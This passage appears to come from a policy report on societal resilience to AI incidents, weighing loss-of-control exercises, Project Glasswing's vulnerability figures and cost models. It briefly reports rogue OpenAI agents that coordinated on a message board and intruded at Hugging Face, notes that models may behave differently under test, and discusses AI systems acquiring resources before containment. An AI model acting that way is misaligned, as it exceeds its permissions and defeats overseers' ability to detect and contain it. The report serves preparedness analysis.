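Smith and colleagues designed the scenario to explore loss of control, so the exercise isn't evidence of how likely such a crisis is. The scenario was also so severe that many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far. This supports preparing early, but a milder scenario might have shown more clearly which preparations would work.

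### No agreed point at which to declare an emergency

Another RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found a gap earlier in the response, before national leaders would meet. Governments and developers had no common way to recognise a loss of control and no clear threshold for when one should trigger an emergency response. They disagreed about which abilities could lead to a loss of control and which warning signs mattered.

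Detection relied mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring. A model might behave differently in a test than in ordinary use, and anyone who downloads an open model can modify it with little oversight. Somani and colleagues also warn that containment could fail if an AI system gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed.

They recommend a shared definition, agreed criteria for detection, regular training exercises, and containment measures that people can use quickly. They also want governments to consider compulsory reporting.

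Some of this has since happened. The October 2026 guidance defines a control incident, and OpenAI has a rule for pausing work when staff can't quickly dismiss an alert. But each organisation still sets its own severity levels, and OpenAI's rule covers only when its staff should stop a test. It doesn't cover when a government should call an emergency meeting. So a developer could follow its own plan and officials could still learn of the problem too late to protect anyone else.

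### What exercises can and can't measure

RAND's four runs of the exercise are good evidence that experienced people, given this scenario, would lack information and tools they consider important. Several needs came up in every run, which makes them less likely to reflect one group's interests. But the runs produced a long list of needs with no estimate of how much damage meeting each one would prevent or what it would cost. After two hours in a simulated crisis, participants may also have asked for almost anything that sounded helpful.

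RAND plans further runs of its exercise in which participants may be able to identify the attacker quickly or have better-protected infrastructure. Comparing these with the original runs could show whether a new capability changes people's decisions, but not whether the new decisions would save lives, because the researchers would have to invent the consequences.

Measuring the damage that exercises prevent requires comparing how rehearsed and unrehearsed organizations actually perform. For example, a health authority could randomly choose 20 of its 40 hospitals to rehearse the failure of a shared AI system, then compare how long the two groups take to restore services in the next real outage or in an unannounced drill. If the rehearsed hospitals took six hours on average and the others nine, the authority could estimate the harm avoided in those three hours.

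National crises are too rare for this kind of trial, but agencies can test parts of the response. They can measure how long it takes to switch a water plant to manual control, or to reach someone at an AI company who can stop a model. Repeating these drills would show whether the times had improved.

Finding a weakness doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it. Waymo's emergency hotline failed San Francisco's dispatchers in June 2025 and again during the blackout six months later.

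## Whether resilience lowers the total cost of AI incidents

Backup systems, drills and emergency staff cost money even in years without an emergency. Whether they are worth the price depends on how much damage AI incidents do and how much of it a prepared society avoids. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that the savings could be decisive, so that a country that gets advanced AI late but handles accidents well could end up better off than the country that got it first.

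### Why AI accidents may be normal

Jackson builds on *Normal Accidents* by the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that in some systems no safety device can prevent every accident. These systems are complex, so failures combine in ways the designers never considered, as when one fault starts a fire and another silences the fire alarm. They are also tightly coupled, meaning processes run fast and operators can't easily stop them or isolate the broken part. A university is complex too, but it has enough time and slack to respond to problems, so its accidents rarely spread.

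AI agents can make a system both more complex and more tightly coupled. They act quickly and sometimes unpredictably, and companies are connecting them to already complicated networks. Jackson concludes that people should expect regular AI accidents even if prevention is good. Most would be far smaller than a national catastrophe, but enough of them could offset much of AI's benefit.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies Perrow's idea of a normal accident to the intrusion at Hugging Face. The description partly fits, because nobody at OpenAI had planned for the agents' message board, but staff had a warning two weeks before the intrusion and could have stopped the test. Calling an avoidable accident "normal" can make it sound unavoidable. Jackson's argument depends only on the weaker claim that prevention will fail to stop some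 accidents, which the events of 2026 support well.

### Four possible futures

Jackson describes four futures between radical abundance and human extinction. All of them assume the same large benefit from AI, and only the cost of incidents changes. The costs in the last column are invented, and assume that AI brings benefits of 100 a year:

| Scenario | Incidents | How far the damage spreads | Example cost |
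|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Significant net benefit | Mostly small, with large ones rare | Little or not at all | 20 |
| 2. Small net benefit | More frequent or larger | Sometimes beyond the company responsible | 98 |
| 3. Small net cost | Major disruption fairly often | Across industries and perhaps countries | 102 |
| 4. Significant net cost | Frequent and destructive, near catastrophe | Worldwide, with the same victims hit repeatedly | 200 |

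Resilience matters more in the scenarios further down the table because the same percentage saving applies to a larger total. Cutting costs by 5% saves 1 in the first scenario and 10 in the fourth. It also matters whether incidents spread. A careful company can mostly protect itself through its own conduct if incidents stay within the company that caused them, but if they spread, it also needs protection from everyone else's mistakes.

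Jackson compares AI incidents to fires and looks for firebreaks. A company can cap the number of orders an AI agent may place in an hour, so that a mistake in ordering one spare part doesn't lead to an order for thousands. A water utility can keep its manual controls working. A data centre operator can develop ways to shut down one customer's system without cutting off the others. Someone who lets an agent manage their money can keep a second account that the agent can't access.

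Some of these measures prevent incidents and others limit the damage. Jackson calls them all "resilience and risk management". Most of them work regardless of who or what caused the incident. For example, a utility can switch to manual control before anyone knows whether a foreign state, a criminal or a runaway AI agent was responsible. Participants in RAND's crisis exercise were looking for options of this kind.

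### A 5% cost advantage

The paper illustrates the argument with a graph of two competitors. The winner gets advanced AI first. The runner-up gets it later, but its incidents cost 5% less. The graph has no numbers on it, so these calculations use the invented figures for the two middle scenarios:

| | Winner's costs | Runner-up's costs | Winner's net result | Runner-up's net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
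| Scenario 2 | 98 | 93.1 | +2 | +6.9 |
| Scenario 3 | 102 | 96.9 | −2 | +3.1 |

In Scenario 2, the small cost advantage more than triples the yearly net benefit. If the runner-up starts five years late, the winner has accumulated a net benefit of 10 by then. The runner-up then closes the gap by 4.9 a year and catches up after about two years.

In Scenario 3, a small net loss becomes a gain. The runner-up is ahead even before it has the technology, because the winner loses 2 a year while the runner-up loses nothing. This lead assumes that the winner's accidents hurt no one else, but Jackson describes this scenario as one in which damage spreads widely. If a tenth of the costs, again reduced by 5%, reach the runner-up while it waits, it loses about 48 over the five years, compared with the winner's 10, and needs another seven and a half years to catch up.

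The change from loss to gain also depends on costs being close to benefits. If benefits are 100, a 5% reduction in costs turns a loss into a gain only if costs are between 100 and about 105. If costs are 200, a country has to halve them to break even.

The largest omission is the price of resilience. Suppose a programme costs 4 a year and reduces incident costs by 5%. It pays for itself only if incidents would otherwise cost more than 80 a year:

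4 ÷ 0.05 = 80

In Scenario 3, the programme saves 5.1 and costs 4, so the net loss falls from 2 to 0.9. In Scenario 1, it saves 1, which is 3 less than it costs. Nobody knows which scenario will happen, so buying resilience is like buying insurance. If all four scenarios were equally likely, the programme would save 5.25 on average, 1.25 more than it costs. A government that thought Scenario 1 much more likely than the others should buy a cheaper programme.

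Resilience can also reduce the benefits of AI. An agent that waits for human approval gets less done, and Jackson acknowledges that manual fallbacks cost money to maintain and are less efficient to run. The graph keeps costs constant over time, and the scenarios leave out who gains and loses within a country. The 5% is only an illustration. Jackson doesn't estimate how much any particular measure would save, which a finance ministry would want to know.

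### Early access to the Mythos model

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, a large effort to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. It gave about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The aim was for them to fix flaws in their software before attackers had an equally capable model. Anthropic withheld the model from general release because, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse.

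The head start was short, as Anthropic kept this class of model entirely from the public for only nine weeks. On 2 June it extended access to about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Fable 5 passes questions on some risky topics to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*. The less restricted Mythos 5 went to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports.

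In October, Anthropic expanded a separate programme that gives vetted security workers models with fewer safeguards. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) describes three levels of access. The first is for defensive work such as responding to incidents, the second adds authorised test attacks, and the third is for a few organisations that test safety systems. Of 50 cybersecurity tasks, the safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary users, 46 at the first level and none at the second. The programme could help investigators like those at Hugging Face, who had to switch models during an emergency, but only if they have already been approved for a high enough level.

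### Flaws found and flaws fixed

AI found flaws much faster than people could fix them. Anthropic (2026) publishes figures for its scans of open-source software, which anyone can inspect and which volunteers often maintain. These were the totals on 2 November:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
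| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Known to have a fix | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them, and each fix protects only the users who install it. Some of the unfixed flaws may not be real, because 3,225 of the reports went out without an outside review.

The main shortage is people to check reports and write fixes. In May, Anthropic wrote that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to fix and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. Companies that own their code can move faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos. Business customers used one of Anthropic's public models to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

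In October, Anthropic reported a much larger total for Glasswing's partners, at least 129,000 verified flaws found between April and July. Of these and another 5,500 from open-source scans, more than 33,000 were rated high or critical. Anthropic considers the count of serious flaws far too low because it comes from a survey that only some partners answered. These totals don't show how many flaws were fixed. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can't see the flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly repair in their own products. The 12% rate for open-source software may therefore be a poor guide to the project as a whole.

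The security company VulnCheck is much more critical. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes because it relies on the status markings in Anthropic's public ledger, which are less complete than the dashboard's count of 629. Cornelißen concludes that some of the criticism is valid and some of it misreads the figures.

VulnCheck's evidence about wasted effort is stronger. Anthropic now runs a scanning service that leaves more of the checking to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor flaws and had not yet assessed nine. Each false alarm takes time that maintainers could have spent fixing real flaws.

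In a June blog post, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, security expert Schneier (2026) objected that Anthropic expected people to trust figures without the details behind them. Anthropic delays publishing flaws because doing so before users have installed the fix would help attackers. It has since released details of some flaws, but outsiders still can't check most of the partner totals.

### Whether later attacks did less damage

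Early access was meant to reduce harm from attacks, but no one has yet measured well whether it did. By November, VulnCheck had linked 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two of them. The number may be low because maintainers fixed the other flaws in time. But if attackers were never likely to use those flaws, it is little evidence that early access reduced harm.

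The first 50 organisations got access eight weeks before the next 150, so researchers could check whether the first group suffered fewer or less costly breaches in the following months. The comparison would be imperfect because Anthropic chose the first group for the importance of its software, which also makes the group a more attractive target.

A simple formula shows what the benefit depends on:

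share of attacks avoided = F × P × I

Suppose defenders are the first to find 60% of the flaws attackers would have used, someone fixes 12% of those, and 70% of users install the fix before an attack. Early access then prevents about 5% of the attacks (0.60 × 0.12 × 0.70), the same size as the cost advantage in Jackson's graph. If 80% of the flaws found were fixed, as might happen when companies repair their own products, early access would prevent about 34% of the attacks. If defenders found every flaw but still only 12% were fixed, it would prevent about 8%. After a certain point, money for maintainers probably does more good than a better model for finding flaws.

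Users also have less time to install fixes. VulnCheck found that the median time between a flaw's publication and its first use by attackers fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’*). More than 100,000 flaws had been published by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. But the number marked for urgent repair has barely grown, so the danger has probably risen much less than the number of published flaws.

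Serious attacks have continued. Slashdot's *More Cyberattacks. But Will They Force Us To Better Secure Our Systems?* (2026) repeats CBS News reports of attacks on several American institutions in November, including a breach of the Air Force's main cloud platform. There might have been more attacks without early access, so these don't show that it failed.

### Outages during repairs

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, four major American systems failed. Microsoft 365 was down for nearly 24 hours. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded all flights for more than four hours, and airlines cancelled over 9,100 flights that day. Customers of two large banks couldn't access their money, and the National Security Agency lost the use of its classified internal network. Lichtenberg notes that most of these failures happened while someone was changing or fixing something.

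Nicole Perlroth, a cybersecurity writer, argued that AI is uncovering flaws so quickly that companies rush out updates that break things. McAfee (2026), in *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington*, relays a newspaper report that bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress much the same. The newspaper relied on three anonymous sources. The explanation also doesn't fit every case. The transport secretary blamed the flight stoppage on a contractor who was replacing copper wiring, and Microsoft traced its outage to an update from July.

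If rushed repairs did cause some of the outages, those losses count against resilience, and Jackson's graph omits them. Perrow had already warned that an added safety device can create new ways for a system to fail.

Companies can lower the risk of a bad update by trying it on a few machines first, though the delay gives attackers more time to use the flaw it fixes. Suppose a three-day trial raises the chance of a $10 million attack from 1% to 1.5%, but lowers the chance that a bad update causes a $5 million outage from 2% to 0.5%. The trial adds $50,000 in expected losses from attacks and saves $75,000 in expected losses from outages, so it is worth doing. If attackers were already using the flaw, the trial could easily add more expected losses than it saves.

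### What cyclone shelters in Bangladesh suggest about AI

The evidence on resilience is better for natural disasters, which recur often enough for researchers to compare outcomes. Haque and colleagues (2012), in *Reduced death rates from cyclones in Bangladesh*, put the death toll at 500,000 for the 1970 cyclone and 4,234 for Cyclone Sidr in 2007, a fall of more than 99%. Between the two storms, Bangladesh developed early warnings, evacuation plans, embankments and concrete shelters. The death toll also depends on a storm's strength, where it strikes and the tide, so we can't attribute the whole fall to preparation.

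Comparing people within one storm avoids most of that problem. *Risk factors for mortality in the Bangladesh cyclone of 1991* (Bern et al., 1993) covers 1,123 people caught in a cyclone that killed about 140,000. About 22% of those who did not reach a brick or concrete building died, while everyone who reached one survived. The people who reached one may have been stronger or lived closer, but the gap is large enough to leave little doubt that the buildings saved lives.

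Families could move to shelters during Cyclone Sidr, but the storm still caused about $1.7 billion in damage and losses because shelters don't protect houses and crops. An AI emergency plan might similarly save hospital patients while doing little for businesses that lost their data.

Some of the conditions that made this possible also apply to AI. Staff can rehearse a simple protective action, such as disconnecting a computer system from a network or switching it to manual control. But a cyclone gives days of warning, whereas an AI agent can do serious harm within an hour. Attackers, unlike storms, also search for the weakest target. A concrete shelter can survive wind that destroys the houses around it, but a backup that runs on the same AI model as the main system could fail at the same time.

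Warnings also have to reach people who can act on them. Ward (2026), in *A cyber-storm watch went out last month, and almost nobody reported it*, likens alerts about software flaws to storm warnings and complains that the press ignored an important one in October. Coastal villagers hear a few cyclone warnings a year, but the American national database listed 5,461 new software flaws in the busiest week of that month, and a company's security team has to work out which ones concern it.

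### Resilience and restrictions on AI

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* had already recommended it as the main approach to catastrophic risks. That essay argues that drastic controls designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would do harm if AI develops like earlier technologies. The institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* describes the downsides of letting governments restrict what companies release, and acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience instead.

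Project Glasswing doesn't fit neatly on either side of this dispute, because restraint gave people time to build resilience. Defenders had a head start only because Anthropic held the model back. That was the company's own decision, not the kind of government order that the Knight essays criticise. Software companies conventionally allow 90 days before publishing a flaw, and Fable 5 came out after 63 days. From then on, unfixed flaws were safer if Fable 5's safeguards worked.

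Critics of relying on resilience worry that it could excuse careless developers. Suppose a company's AI agents cause $500,000 of expected harm to other people each year, and a $150,000 safety fix would halve it. If the company must compensate the victims, the fix saves it $250,000, so it will pay for it. If a public programme has already halved the harm, the fix saves only $125,000, so the company won't pay for it. Taxpayers have then bought protection that the company would otherwise have provided itself. Charging the company for part of the programme would help, much as Britain makes banks share the cost of reimbursing fraud victims.

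Jackson identifies a different incentive problem, in which a company may decide not to protect itself because failures could still reach it through a less careful partner. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, researchers raised this concern about infrastructure and suggested that businesses coordinate their spending.

Resilience could also come too late. A hospital can't install a backup system and train its staff in a week, and AI may change before it finishes. Jackson cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies already using AI in which only one in five said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. Almost a quarter were making at least moderate use of such agents. But new restrictions also take time to pass and enforce, so delay is a reason to start early on both resilience and restrictions.

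Resilience helps least against the most severe events. Suppose the expected loss from AI is 100 a year, of which 80 comes from catastrophes too large for any society to absorb. Halving the damage from everything else would reduce the loss by 10, while cutting the chance of those catastrophes by a quarter would reduce it by 20. Resilience would do better if containing smaller incidents stopped some of them from growing into catastrophes. Jackson sets the extreme cases aside and writes that the paper is not an argument against prevention.

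Strong prevention may not be politically possible, which is one reason to invest in resilience anyway. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a RAND study in which 24 American experts assessed 11 kinds of legal and policy measures over three rounds. The panel was not very hopeful about most of them and grew more doubtful about their feasibility as the study went on. It thought voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks were the most promising. Mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on who may do what ranked last.

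The panel thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely for five to ten years. But it considered only how to make a catastrophe less likely, so its answers can't establish that money spent on limiting damage would do more good than money spent on prevention. The experts answered in January and February 2025, before California's reporting law and the intrusions of 2026, either of which might have changed their view of what is feasible.

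### Whether small incidents prompt preparation

Jackson thinks accidents that do little harm could be a good sign, because companies learn from failed experiments. Companies' record of learning from incidents in 2026 is mixed. The Hugging Face intrusion prompted changes at several companies, but OpenAI had let its tests continue or resume after three earlier warnings, and Waymo's emergency hotline failed San Francisco twice.

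These few cases suggest that an incident prompts more change when it harms an outsider and becomes public. Near misses that stay inside a company may make staff complacent, because each one seems to show that the existing safeguards are good enough. If so, reporting near misses outside the company would be valuable partly because outsiders are less inclined to dismiss them.

Small incidents also mainly prepare people for similar ones. A wave of voice-cloning fraud gives banks a reason to freeze accounts faster, but it does not help a health service prepare for an epidemic. The LEAP forecasters disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first.

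How much a warning helps depends on how long people take to act on it. Suppose that warning incidents happen at a rate of 20% a year and major disasters at 2%, independently of each other. The chance that a warning comes first is:

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.02) ≈ 91%

If preparation then takes three years, the chance of getting through those years without a disaster is exp(−0.06), or about 94%. Multiplying the two gives an 86% chance that the society is ready in time and a 14% chance that the disaster comes first. If the society starts preparing now, without waiting for a warning, the chance that the disaster comes first is about 6%.

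In *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*, testimony to two House subcommittees in December, Leiserson (2026) cited three recent cyber incidents and an outage as warnings and asked Congress to strengthen the country's institutions. Bangladesh at first made only part of the preparation it needed, even after a cyclone killed half a million people in 1970. It set up a volunteer warning programme within two years but still had far too few shelters when the 1991 storm arrived.
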